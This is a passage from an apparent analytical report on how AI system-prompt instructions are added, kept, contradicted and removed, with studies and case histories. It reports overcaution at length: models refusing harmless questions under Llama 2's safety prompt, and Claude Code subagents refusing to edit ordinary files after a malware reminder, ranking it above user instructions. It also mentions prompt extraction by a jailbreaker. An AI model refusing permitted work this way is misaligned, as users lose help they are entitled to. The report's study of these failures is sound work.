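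### How accuracy changes as the window fills

Eliav ran another experiment on length alone, using a program to generate an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures so that no model could know the answers from training. Eliav then cut the encyclopedia to lengths between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the factual questions correctly. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 scored between 67% and 87%, depending on whether the text was in prose, plain lists, Markdown or tables, while Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at 93% or higher.

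The models never made up an answer to the 5,760 questions that the text didn't cover, but they declined to answer more often as the prompt got longer. When asked to confirm a false statement about the encyclopedia, Haiku 4.5 gave no answer 0% of the time at 2,000 tokens and 90% of the time at 128,000. Sonnet 5 went from 15% at 2,000 tokens to 79% at 512,000. A company that counts refusals in long conversations could easily mistake these for safety refusals.

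*Context Rot*, a report by Chroma, which makes databases for AI applications, covers 18 older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and reports that performance became less reliable as inputs got longer, even on simple tasks. Neither experiment is a reason to delete a 2,000-token safety block, which adds almost nothing to the length.

The greater worry is that a rule at the top of the context window gets farther from the latest message as the conversation grows. Mu and colleagues filled conversations with 5, 10 or 20 examples of unrelated tasks, then tested whether the model followed its system prompt. A small Llama model that they had trained to follow such prompts did worse with more examples when they came as separate turns, but not when they came in a single message. A trained-in policy has the advantage of not depending on a position in the window, but long conversations can weaken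 trained behaviour too. None of these studies measured whether a refusal rule at the top still works after 200,000 tokens.

### What repeated and outdated instructions do

The best figures on redundancy come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a guide for developers that recommends stating each instruction once. In a sample of the company's internal coding tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional. The guide's advice combines removing repeated instructions and examples with simplifying tool descriptions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of removing repetition.

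It also warns that repeating rules such as "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe actions that the user expects it to take. In a coding agent, this is similar to a false refusal, and it fits Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that firmer wording mostly makes models more cautious. Besides wasting tokens, repetition can change how strongly the model applies a rule.

Old instructions can cause trouble when a newer model no longer needs them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers not to carry over every instruction from an older prompt, because earlier models needed more help and the extra steps can now make answers mechanical. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says developers should reconsider old lines such as "be concise" because GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default than earlier models. Keeping such a line can make a concise model's answers too short.

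Safety instructions could become outdated in the same way. A company might write a stern line about self-harm for a model that was too lenient, train the next model to handle the subject well, and keep the line. The new model would then be stricter than anyone intended. OpenAI's method for finding such lines is to start from a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions at a time, and rerun the same tests.

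### When instructions contradict each other

In its prompting guide for GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) warned that contradictory instructions could hurt that model more than others, because it uses reasoning tokens trying to reconcile them. The guide's example is the prompt for an assistant that books medical appointments. The assistant must not schedule an appointment without the patient's recorded consent, but in urgent cases it must assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient. It can't follow both instructions when an urgent patient hasn't consented.

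OpenAI has repeated the advice for later models, but the symptom has changed. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI told developers to correct unwanted behaviour by checking for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following long instructions but more sensitive to whatever is in its context. Conflicting guidance in a skill file (task instructions that the model loads when needed) may make it stop work early, and OpenAI strongly recommends auditing such files. The newer GPT-6.2 guide has no separate warning about contradictions, which may mean that the problem has eased or only that the guide is shorter.

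This is advice from a developer about its own models, and few measurements have been published. Deccan AI, a company that sells training data, tested models on prompts that were clean, in tension or contradictory. GPT-5.2 scored about 70% in all three conditions because it tended to point out conflicts and propose a way forward. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 78.6% on prompts in tension but 44.8% on contradictory ones, where it more often silently tried to satisfy both instructions and satisfied neither.

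Conflict may also explain part of the crowding effect. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested prompts with up to ten instructions and found that tension between them was an important reason why models followed fewer as the number grew. Ten instructions make 45 pairs that could clash, and eighty make 3,160. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, reports that models are only moderately accurate at resolving conflicts and sometimes follow the lower-priority instruction more reliably than the higher-priority one.

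### Two drug rules that disagree

Suppose a chat app's prompt contains two rules about drugs, each reasonable by itself. One, written by a safety team, prohibits giving doses of illegal drugs, except for information that could save a life. The other, added a year earlier by a different team, prohibits answering any question about doses and requires the model to refer the user to a pharmacist.

| Request | Under the drug rule | Under the medical rule |
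|---|---|---|
| How much ecstasy to take at a party | Refuse | Refuse |
| Whether a friend who took three ecstasy tablets and feels very hot is in danger | Answer | Refuse |
| How much paracetamol to give a six-year-old | Rule doesn't apply | Refuse |

The rules conflict in the case of the overheated friend. If the drug rule only allows the life-saving answer, a refusal breaks neither rule, and the exception has no effect. If it requires the answer, no reply satisfies both rules. The instruction hierarchy can't resolve the conflict, because both rules are in the same system message and have the same rank. The company may not notice the problem, because the rules agree on the party question, which is the kind of request a test of drug refusals would contain.

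Suppose the company has trained the drug policy, including the exception, into the model. With neither rule in the prompt, the model would probably tell the user to call an ambulance, but if the prompt includes the medical rule, it may refer the user to a pharmacist because it has also learned to obey system messages. Deleting the medical rule would therefore make the product safer. Combining the two rules into one that states the exceptions once would also work, and would still give some protection if training had missed something.

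### An audit of three coding tools

Real prompts contain overlapping instructions. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) searched the system prompts of three coding tools (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI) for instructions that interfere with each other.

Mason divided Claude Code's 1,490-line prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by topic and by whether it was an order, a ban, advice or information. Five rules defined what to look for in pairs of blocks, such as an order and a ban on the same subject, or the same text in two places. Code can check some of the rules, and a language model checks the rest. Comparing only blocks that share a topic or have opposing labels cut about 15,680 possible checks to between 100 and 200.

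This produced 21 patterns of interference, of which Mason rated 4 critical, 3 major and 14 minor. The 4 critical patterns are contradictory pairs that all involve the same conflict. Two passages tell the model to use its to-do list tool constantly, but the instructions for committing code and for opening a pull request forbid it. Thirteen of the others are overlaps, such as the rule to read a file before editing it, which appears in three places with slightly different wording. The copies are consistent for now, but someone could edit one and forget the rest. Anthropic has also found conflicting instructions in Claude Code.

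Mason also used a looser method on all three prompts. A language model read the prompt and noted anything interesting. Another model then read the prompt and those notes, with instructions not to repeat them, and the process continued until the models voted to stop. Each model rated its own findings on a scale from "curious" to "alarming", where "alarming" meant certain to cause failures.

| Tool | Lines | Models used | Findings | Curious | Notable | Concerning | Alarming |
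|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,490 | 10 | 116 | 34 | 36 | 34 | 12 |
| Codex CLI | 298 | 2 | 15 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 245 | 3 | 21 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 2 |

The totals depend on how many models reviewed each prompt as well as on the prompts themselves. After two models, the counts were 30 for Claude Code, 15 for Codex CLI and 17 for Gemini CLI. Most of the Codex findings concern structure, such as an empty section or confusion over whether the assistant is "GPT-5.2" or "Codex CLI". Mason stated in an October 2026 correction that nobody recorded a human verdict on any of the 152 findings, and that the instruction not to repeat earlier notes kept the models from confirming each other's findings. There is therefore no way to tell how many of the findings are real.

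Mason's main evidence that faults reported by models can be real is one in Gemini CLI. When a conversation gets too long, the tool replaces it with a summary in a fixed format, which becomes the model's only memory of what came before. The format has no field for the preferences users have saved, so Mason concludes that they are lost. Google had separately filed an urgent bug about the same summary system, and fixed it in January 2026, but that bug was an endless loop, and the fix didn't address the missing field. The bug shows that the models had pointed to a part of the program that did have problems, but it doesn't confirm the fault they described. Safety rules in the system prompt wouldn't be lost this way, because the model reads that prompt on every request, but rules added during the conversation might be.

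Only one of the 21 labelled patterns concerns safety text, and there is no count of how many of the 152 looser findings do. In that one pattern, Claude Code's security policy appeared twice, word for word, and Mason rated the duplication minor. Nine of the ten models reported something about security or trust in Claude Code's prompt, but Mason's example, that an attacker might imitate the reminders the tool inserts into conversations, is a weakness in the tool's design and has little to do with refusal rules. Coding prompts consist mostly of instructions about tools and workflow, so the low count is weak evidence about chat apps, whose prompts cover self-harm, drugs and politics.

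The audit examined the text of prompts, not how models behave when given them, so the contradictions may do less harm than the ratings suggest. Gloaguen and colleagues, whom Mason cites, provide the closest evidence on behaviour. They found that instruction files written by language models made coding agents succeed less often and raised costs by 20–23%.

Users' complaints are unlikely to reveal conflicts in a prompt. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, classified 3,864 bug reports about the same three tools. Most concerned failures in calling tools or running commands, and they note that users rarely file a bug report when a model misunderstands its instructions. When a chat app sends a user to a pharmacist, the user has even less reason to suspect a conflict in a prompt they can't see. Mason's looser search of all three prompts cost about 27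 cents in model fees, excluding one pass that ran on a subscription, so a provider could afford to run a similar search every time it edits its prompt.

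## What published system prompts keep and drop

When a company releases a new model in its chat app, it has to decide which instructions to keep from the old prompt. Anthropic has published dated system prompts for its Claude apps since July 2024, so anyone can compare versions to see what the company added, kept and deleted. Nobody ran these changes as an experiment, so they can't show what effect a deleted line had, but they cover real products over more than two years.

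### The archives

In August 2026, Anthropic's index listed 29 prompts for 17 models. The documentation pages are in several languages, but the prompts are in English. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) contains the Fable 5 prompt dated 9 June, and its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the successor to that prompt, dated 1 September. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains three versions, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November.

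Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, split the archive of Claude system prompts into one file per model and per model family, then loaded the files into git, the tool programmers use to track edits. Willison dated each edit to the day of the original prompt. Git can produce a diff, which shows the text that differs between two versions. In September Willison rebuilt the collection and added automatic summaries of each change. An OpenAI model writes them, partly because Willison doesn't trust Claude to summarise instructions that may affect its own opinions.

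xAI began posting the prompts of its Grok chatbot on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in May 2025, after the unauthorized prompt change described earlier. OpenAI and Google don't publish the prompts of their chat apps. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, calls Anthropic the only major lab that does, a count that leaves out xAI. The detailed comparisons between versions nearly all concern Claude, and one company's habits may not be typical.

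Anthropic's archive also leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools and the instructions for features such as memory and web search. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it posted a prompt of 31,881 characters. That is about 3% of the 953,659 characters that a jailbreaker extracted from Claude Code the same day, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了*, 2026). Claude Code has its own instructions and tools, so the published prompt is probably a larger share of the chat app's full prompt. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) uses an extracted copy of the chat prompt that includes some of the unpublished parts.

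The published part of the prompt is growing. It was about 22,000 characters for Fable 5 and 28,000 for Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2's is nearly 50% longer than the one from June. By contrast, Anthropic cut Claude Code's prompt by 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*.

### Prompts as patches

In a November 2024 interview, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character and has written parts of its system prompts, described how lines are added and removed. Lex Fridman asked her why Anthropic had removed a rule against opening replies with "Certainly" and similar words (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

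Askell explained that Claude had picked up the habit during training. The rule listed several such words because a model told to avoid one of them would switch to another. Anthropic then improved the training so that the habit faded, and could then delete the rule. Askell called the prompt a "less robust but faster" way of solving problems, since it is easy to revise.

Askell also explained the emphatic wording. Telling the model never to do something is meant to reduce a habit from 20% or 30% of replies to perhaps a couple of percent, though these were rough illustrative figures, not measurements. A 2% failure rate is harmless for an unwanted "sure" but would be serious in conversations about suicide. She was talking about filler words and did not say when Anthropic would remove a safety rule.

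If Anthropic always worked this way, it would add a line to the prompt when someone noticed a fault after training, train the next model to do without the line, and then remove it. The fault would not return. The table shows what happened in four comparisons.

| Versions compared | Style and quality | Facts | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 (May 2025) | Removed: fixes for counting letters and for stale imagery in poems. Added: no flattering openings | None reported | Added: refuse malicious code |
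| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | Removed: bans on actions between asterisks and on "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Added: shorter answers, fewer questions before starting | Removed: who is US president | Added: disordered eating. Expanded: child safety |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Added: ban on the same three words, shorter answers. Loosened: limits on bullet points | Updated: knowledge cutoff | Added: copyright, claims that self-harm helps. Rewritten: illegal drugs. Removed: most rules against encouraging reliance |
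| Opus 5, same model (July to November 2026) | Added: plain writing, not quoting users back to them, equal treatment of politicians | Updated: list of current models | Added: children's medicine doses, talking to people in crisis |

Copyright is in the safety column because it concerns what the model should refuse, although the risk is mostly to the company and rights holders.

### Style fixes and facts

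The change from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 fits Askell's account well. Breunig had suspected that many odd lines in the 3.7 prompt were hotfixes. One told Claude to think step by step when counting letters, because chatbots were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". In June 2025 Breunig reported that all of these lines were gone from the Claude 4 prompt. Without the instruction, the new model answered correctly when Breunig asked it about "strawberry", but one famous question is weak evidence about the other hotfixes.

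Claude 4's prompt also had a new patch, a rule against opening with praise for the user's question. About a month earlier, an OpenAI update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Breunig thinks Anthropic had no time to train against the same fault, so it used the prompt instead. The rule is missing from the Fable 5 prompt a year later, as we would expect from Askell's account.

The Opus 4.7 prompt omitted the earlier ban on "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused the words. Fable 5's prompt, two months later, doesn't mention them either. The ban returned in the Opus 5 prompt of 24 July, with the added explanation that such words make Claude come across as insincere. It is also in Fable 5.1's prompt, and it was still in Opus 5's on 9 November.

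Breunig saw the line as new in Fable 5.1 and suggested that either the habit was hard to train out or someone reported it too late. In both cases, the fault came back after Anthropic had felt able to remove the patch. It is reasonable to delete a line that one model no longer needs, but the next model may need it again, so a provider that deletes the line should keep testing for the fault.

Anthropic dropped some style instructions because the instructions themselves caused problems. Fable 5's prompt told Claude to write reports without bullet points unless the user asked for them. Breunig partly blames this for a style that packs short, curt points into dense paragraphs, like a bulleted list without the bullets. Fable 5.1's prompt lets Claude use lists where they help, and explains that formatting feels out of place in a personal chat. In an unpublished part of the prompt, Anthropic replaced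 detailed quotas for web searches, such as three to five for a medium task, with an instruction to use as many as a good answer needs. Breunig suspects that newer models had been following the numbers too literally. Training may have changed too, but these edits corrected faults in the prompt.

Facts are the easiest case. The Opus 4.6 prompt stated that Donald Trump was president because the model's answers otherwise tended to deny it. Its training data ended too early and included his false claims to have won the 2020 election. The prompt for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026, no longer had the line.

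The same thing seems to have happened with an event in June 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. A notice about the suspension appears in the prompt for Opus 5, whose knowledge ends in May, but not in the prompt for Fable 5.1, whose knowledge runs to the end of June.

One fact has stayed in the prompts much longer than this pattern would suggest. The prompts for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 all direct people with eating disorders to a particular helpline, because the National Eating Disorders Association closed its own in 2023, about three years before these models' training data ends. The models have probably learned of the closure, but they have presumably also read many older pages that give the dead number. Giving it out would send someone in distress to a disconnected line, which is more serious than an embarrassing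 mistake about the president.

### What happened to the safety rules

The rule on malicious code appeared in the same prompt as the rule on flattery, which has since been removed. The code rule is still in the prompts for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and all three versions for Opus 5, up to eighteen months after it first appeared, but it has been cut from about 130 words to about 50. The longer version told Claude to refuse to explain or speed up code that seemed malicious, even if the request looked innocent. The shorter one forbids writing, explaining or working on such code, and lists examples such as ransomware and fake websites. Anthropic kept the policy and dropped much of the elaboration, so a company can shorten a safety instruction instead of keeping it in full or removing it.

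Other safety text passed unchanged from one model to the next. The seven rules in the child-safety section and the paragraphs on weapons and malicious code are identical in Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The instructions on disordered eating, new in Opus 4.7, are in every later prompt in the table. By Fable 5 they also told Claude not to invent a psychological explanation for why someone restricts their eating.

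Fable 5.1's prompt added one short sentence instructing Claude not to say that self-harm works or helps, even if the user says so. Willison describes the drug paragraph as new, but it replaced a shorter rule. The Fable 5 rule was that Claude "should generally decline" to give doses, combinations or synthesis instructions, even when the stated aim was to reduce harm. The new version drops "generally" and bars specific protocols outright, but it adds three harm-reduction websites that Claude can send people to. Willison ran a script over the archive and found that no earlier prompt had linked to a site outside Anthropic's own.

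Copyright accounts for most of the added length. The copyright section has more than 4,000 characters, including two worked examples. About a sixth of it covers lyrics, poems and books, and the rest covers pictures that Claude draws by writing code. For example, if a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, Claude should draw a different animal.

However, Anthropic deleted a paragraph about users coming to rely on Claude from the Fable 5.1 prompt. In Fable 5's prompt, that paragraph told Claude never to thank people merely for reaching out, never to ask them to keep talking, and not to keep repeating that it was willing to go on. Another section of the Fable 5.1 prompt still tells Claude not to ask users to stay once they are ready to leave. The deleted paragraph was already missing from the Opus 5 prompt in July.

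Models that run side by side in the same app also have different safety text. Opus 5's prompt has no paragraph on illegal drugs and no copyright section, even in the version of 9 November. Willison's remark that Claude's prompts have always covered illegal substances therefore holds for Opus 5 only if its general ban on helping people make harmful substances counts. A user who switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5 in the middle of a conversation moves to a model without the written drug rule. Opus 5 then depends on its training, on filters, or on text that Anthropic doesn't publish. Anthropic evidently doesn't think every prompt needs to restate every policy.

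### Changes to a model that stayed the same

The three Opus 5 prompts come closest to a controlled comparison. Anthropic says that, from the Claude 4.6 generation on, each model name refers to one fixed snapshot. Opus 5's weights should therefore have been the same in July and November, so training can't explain any changes between those prompts.

By 30 October Anthropic had added a section on children's medicine doses to the prompt. It applies only when the user says the medicine is for a child and the user isn't a healthcare professional asking for work. Claude should then look up the product's label. If it can't, it should refer the person to the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor rather than give a number from memory. In a chat without web search, a parent asking about paracetamol for a six-year-old would get a referral instead of a dose, but the rule wouldn't affect questions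 about adult doses.

Two additions concern people in distress. One tells Claude to express concern and offer resources to someone who may be in a mental health crisis, rather than ask safety-assessment questions. The other limits reflective listening (repeating back what a person has said) where it would amplify bad feelings. Fable 5's prompt had the second rule in June. Anthropic launched Opus 5 without it in July and had added it by the end of October.

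This may be the archive's closest example of a provider leaving out a safety rule and then finding that it was needed. Anthropic may also have just been making its models' prompts consistent, because it often edits several at once. It revised three on 18 January 2026, for example, and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has the same 9 November date as the latest Opus 5 version, nearly seven months after Opus 4.7's release.

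### Why the diffs can't show causes

A new model usually arrives with a new prompt, so the differences between two releases' prompts reflect other changes as well as training. A company may have removed a line because the model had learned the behaviour, because the line was doing harm, or because the company no longer cared about the behaviour. Only testing the new model with and without the line could distinguish these explanations, and the archive contains no such tests.

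A line missing from a newer published prompt may also have moved to an unpublished part, so comparing only the published prompts can overcount deletions. Fable 5.1's published prompt omits Fable 5's instruction to give an abusive user one warning before ending the conversation, but the model described rules for ending conversations to Willison, and these apparently sit in an unpublished block.

Whether an instruction looks new depends on which prompts the reader compares. The ban on "honestly" first appears in the Fable line in September 2026, but across all the models in date order, it had returned by July. A diff also marks the whole rewritten drug paragraph as new, even though much of the policy was old.

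A line in a system prompt also doesn't always correct a fault in the model that uses it. Willison compares system prompts to warning signs, which hint that somebody once did something very stupid, and suggests reading them as lists of what the model used to do. This fits the rule about "Certainly", but Willison (2025) also quotes a rule that Claude needn't apologize to people who are needlessly rude. Anthropic added it to the prompts of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on 19 November 2025, and Opus 4.5 launched with it five days later. Because three models got the rule within a week, it looks more like a decision about how Claude should behave than a response to three separate faults.

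### Possible reasons for the growth

Imperfect training is the explanation with the most direct support, because Anthropic has given its reasons for a few lines elsewhere. It used prompt updates to make up for weaknesses in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled suicide and self-harm, and the new sentence in Fable 5.1's prompt addresses a fault that Anthropic found before launch. Breunig, who had only the diff, guessed that Anthropic also trains on such rules and that this one needed extra reinforcement because models tend to agree with people, which is close to Anthropic's own account.

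Anthropic also kept the rule against suggesting painful substitutes for self-harm, although it knew the new model was already less likely to suggest them. Askell described the opposite approach for "Certainly".

A lawsuit is a plausible reason for the copyright section. Willison doubts it was a coincidence that the rule on lyrics appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of song lyrics. But most of the section is about drawings, which the suit as Willison describes it doesn't concern, and the prompt for Opus 5 in the same app still had no such section two months later. Willison also suggests that Fable may have become good enough at drawing with code for copying to matter, which would explain both facts better. However, Anthropic may cover copyright for Opus 5 in unpublished text, since the prompts mention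 an "ip_reminder" that it can insert. If so, the missing section isn't evidence against the lawsuit as a cause.

The timing of the political instructions is just as hard to explain. Anthropic published the new Opus 5 paragraph on treating politicians alike on 30 October, four days before the US midterm elections, which looks like preparation for them. But on 9 November, six days after the elections, it added longer guidance on helping people decide how to vote.

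Public accountability could also keep safety text in place, because anyone can see a deletion and ask about it. After Anthropic removed the paragraph on reliance, Breunig wrote that it would be good to see the data behind the removal. Breunig supposes that at best the rule had made conversations end abruptly, and at worst it had led people to use Claude less. A company that expects this kind of suspicion has a reason to keep a redundant safety rule. The effect can't be very strong, though, since Anthropic removed the paragraph anyway. Askell also said that she didn't think much about publication when working on prompts, and was sometimes taken aback that a "NEVER" in capitals would be published.

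The last possible explanation is inertia, but that would apply equally to style lines, which Anthropic regularly deletes. Keeping either kind of line adds very few tokens, and proving that it's redundant takes work. A wrong deletion matters far more for a safety rule. If Anthropic removes the word ban too early, Claude says "honestly" too often until the next edit, as seems to have happened in 2026, whereas if it removes the sentence on self-harm too early, a user may be hurt before it notices the mistake.

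## Cases where providers removed instructions or left them in

The archives show which lines a company changed, but seldom what it tested first. A few cases are better documented because the company explained the change or outsiders measured the result. In two of them, a company deleted much or all of a prompt. In three others, an instruction caused damage in a live product until someone found it.

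If a product performs as well after a company deletes part of its prompt, it didn't need the deleted text for whatever the company tested, which may not have included safety. If an instruction does harm, the company should delete or rewrite it. Such cases don't show that old instructions are usually harmful, because companies write incident reports only about instructions that fail.

### Llama 2 without its safety prompt

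Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, with weights that anyone could download and a default system prompt. Lyu and colleagues later restored this safety prompt after fine-tuning. According to a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the prompt told the model to avoid "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" content and made no exceptions for fiction or history.

Users complained that the model refused harmless requests. Meta had claimed a false refusal rate of 0.05%, which *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a 2023 commentary on the release, called clearly false. Meta then recommended no longer using the system prompt by default, citing "evaluation and analysis" but giving no figures. It gave "overly broad instructions to be cautious" as an example of what causes false refusals, and kept the prompt in its code for people who wanted to experiment. Meta adds that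 developers should still use a separate safety classifier, according to a copy of its notice on OpenI, a Chinese platform for AI code.

The figures come from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had criticised the model's refusals in an early version of the paper, and they report that Meta removed the prompt in response to them and other critics. Their test has 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. Most of its 200 unsafe questions are safe ones with a few words changed, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. The researchers read every answer and marked it as a full refusal, a partial refusal (which mixes refusing and answering) or full compliance.

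Researchers tested the largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion weights, with and without its default prompt. They did the same with Mistral 7B, an open model that its makers described as intentionally unmoderated, using a "guardrail" prompt that Mistral wrote for it.

| Answers | Llama 2, default prompt | Llama 2, no prompt | Mistral, no prompt | Mistral, guardrail prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
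| Safe questions: full refusal | 38.0% | 14.0% | 0.8% | 9.6% |
| Safe questions: partial refusal | 21.6% | 15.6% | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| Unsafe questions: full refusal | 99.5% | 97.5% | 23.5% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe questions: partial refusal | 0.5% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| Unsafe questions: full compliance | 0% | 0% | 64.0% | 3.5% |

Without the prompt, Llama 2 fully or partly refused 74 of the safe questions, down from 149. On the unsafe questions, four full refusals became partial ones, and the model never complied in full. If only full refusals count, removing the prompt raised c, which measures reluctance to refuse, from about −1.1 to −0.4. d′, which measures how well the model tells safe questions from unsafe ones, stayed at about 3. The prompt had mostly made the model more cautious, and Gupta and Tanwisuth later found the same with other models.

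The guardrail prompt had a much larger effect on Mistral, cutting full compliance with unsafe questions from 64% to 3.5%. Mistral had little safety policy trained into it, so the prompt wasn't duplicating its training. With the prompt, the model still answered seven unsafe questions in full, and its refusals were inconsistent. It refused to justify discrimination against non-binary or Romani people but justified it against trans and disabled people.

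Llama 2's training made it refuse harmless questions even without the prompt. It fully refused 15 of 25 questions about things like building a weapon in Minecraft, down from 24 with the prompt. GPT-4 fully refused 97.5% of unsafe questions, the same share as Llama 2 without the prompt, but only 6.4% of safe ones. Röttger and colleagues think the models react to words such as "kill" without accounting for the rest of the sentence, and suggest that better training examples could reduce this.

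One line in Llama 2's prompt probably caused refusals by accident. If a question made no sense, the model was supposed to explain why instead of answering incorrectly. With the prompt in place, Llama 2 called questions about blowing up a balloon or hammering in a tack "not meaningful" and didn't answer them. Röttger and colleagues list this as a strange inconsistency, but the model may have been misapplying that line, which was about the quality of answers, not safety.

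The zero in the table does not rule out a small failure rate, since a model that answers 1.5% of unsafe questions would still have about a 5% chance of answering none of 200. Lyu and colleagues did find a small difference in the smallest Llama 2 chat model when they tested 400 direct harmful requests. XSTest's questions are also single English sentences that are not designed to trick the model. Meta's decision looks right for ordinary users asking plain questions, but how much protection it removed against determined users depends partly on whether developers followed the advice to add a classifier.

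### The cut to Claude Code's prompt

Anthropic later removed a different kind of text. In July 2026, it reported that it had cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". According to The Decoder's summary of a talk by Thariq Shihipar, who wrote Anthropic's post, early models needed short prompts with many examples and restrictions. Prompts then grew as models got better at understanding them, and they are now shrinking again.

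The rules on code comments are the post's main example. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. It also forbade planning documents unless the user asked for them. The comment rule was wrong for very complex code and for users with their own preferences, but older models often wrote incorrect comments without it, so Anthropic accepted the tradeoff. The new prompt tells Claude to write code that reads like the surrounding code and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

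The contradictory instructions quoted earlier, from the same post, were also about comments. Anthropic says such conflicts arise because a single request can combine instructions from the system prompt, the user and skill files. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder. A company that shortens its own prompt removes only the conflicting instructions in that prompt.

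Anthropic moved some of the 80% elsewhere. Its instructions for code review and verification are now in skills, which the model loads when it needs them. It had also repeated some tool instructions in the system prompt, because earlier models sometimes needed to read them twice or were more likely to follow text near the end of the context window. Those instructions now appear only in the tool descriptions. Anthropic therefore gave up less guidance than the 80% figure suggests, though the cut does show that the model doesn't need all of that guidance on every request.

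Anthropic had cut style rules from Claude Code's prompt before. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, a developer's comparison of the prompt before and after a September 2025 release, shows it shrinking from 188 lines to 169. Anthropic relaxed rules whose failure would annoy a user. An order to answer in fewer than four lines became a general preference, and a ban on comments disappeared. The same release expanded a single rule about git, where a mistake could destroy work, into a list. The new rules forbade overwriting the main copy of a project's history or skipping automatic checks, and allowed irreversible commands only at the user's explicit request.

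Anthropic may also have restored the ban on comments after removing it, as it did with the ban on "honestly" in the chat app's prompts. The rule it quoted in July 2026 is much the same as the one it dropped in September 2025, but the post doesn't date the quoted rule.

Anthropic tested the cut on coding tasks, so the result is weak evidence about refusals. *Claude Code System Prompt* reproduces a copy of the prompt from December 2025. That copy opens with a paragraph telling the model to help with authorized security testing and to refuse requests for destructive techniques, mass targeting or denial-of-service attacks. Mason's audit found the security policy in the prompt twice, so one instance could be removed without losing content. Anthropic doesn't say in its post what happened to either.

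A coding test couldn't detect the loss of that paragraph, because a task such as fixing a failing program involves nothing the paragraph would forbid. A model that no longer refused anything could get the same score, and might even do slightly better because it wouldn't turn down the occasional legitimate task.

Anthropic's safety results for the same model are less favourable to deleting instructions. Anthropic reports in its system card for Opus 5 that the claude.ai safety instructions improved the handling of harmful requests. It also notes that in longer conversations, the model's answers tended to be longer and more detailed than is desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, such as advice to someone who uses drugs. Coding tests would not detect that fault either. These findings are compatible with the result more favourable to deletion, which concerns a coding agent's working rules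 rather than a chat app's safety instructions.

A developer who later measured the prompt found that the Opus 5 version had grown by 72%. If the 72% is relative to the trimmed prompt, the new version is at most about 34% of the original length (0.2 × 1.72), so most of the cut remains. If it is relative to a longer version, more of the cut has been undone.

A percentage like this also depends on what the developer counts as the prompt. *Claude System Prompt Extraction* gives about 73,500 characters for a version that ran Opus 4.5 and 94,000 for a later one that ran Opus 4.6, a 28% increase that came mostly from new tools for running teams of agents. The text that a jailbreaker later extracted for Fable 5.2 is about ten times longer than either, so it must include much more than the core instructions. Growth of this kind doesn't show that the cut went too far, which would require comparing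 the wording to see whether lines that Anthropic had deleted came back.

### A malware warning on every file read

In spring 2026, Claude Code also had a safety instruction outside its system prompt. When the model read a file, the tool returned the contents with a reminder to consider whether the file was malware. The reminder also included the instruction that the model "MUST refuse to improve or augment the code". Anthropic presumably meant the refusal to apply only to malware, but that sentence doesn't repeat the condition.

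Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, sometimes refused to edit harmless code. A blog post, *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, describes a developer's GitHub report of the problem. The developer had assigned five subagents, which are extra instances of a model that work in parallel on parts of a job, to one set of changes. Two finished, but three read their files and then refused to edit them. When the main agent asked why, one answered, "Harness-level system reminders take precedence over user instructions in my operational rules." (The harness is the software around the model, here Claude Code.) The model was ranking its instructions as it was trained to, but the higher-ranked instruction was badly worded.

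The developer estimated that 40–60% of subagents refused when several ran in parallel. If refusals are independent, a group of five subagents would all finish between 1% and 8% of the time. This is one person's estimate, and the rate could differ for other projects.

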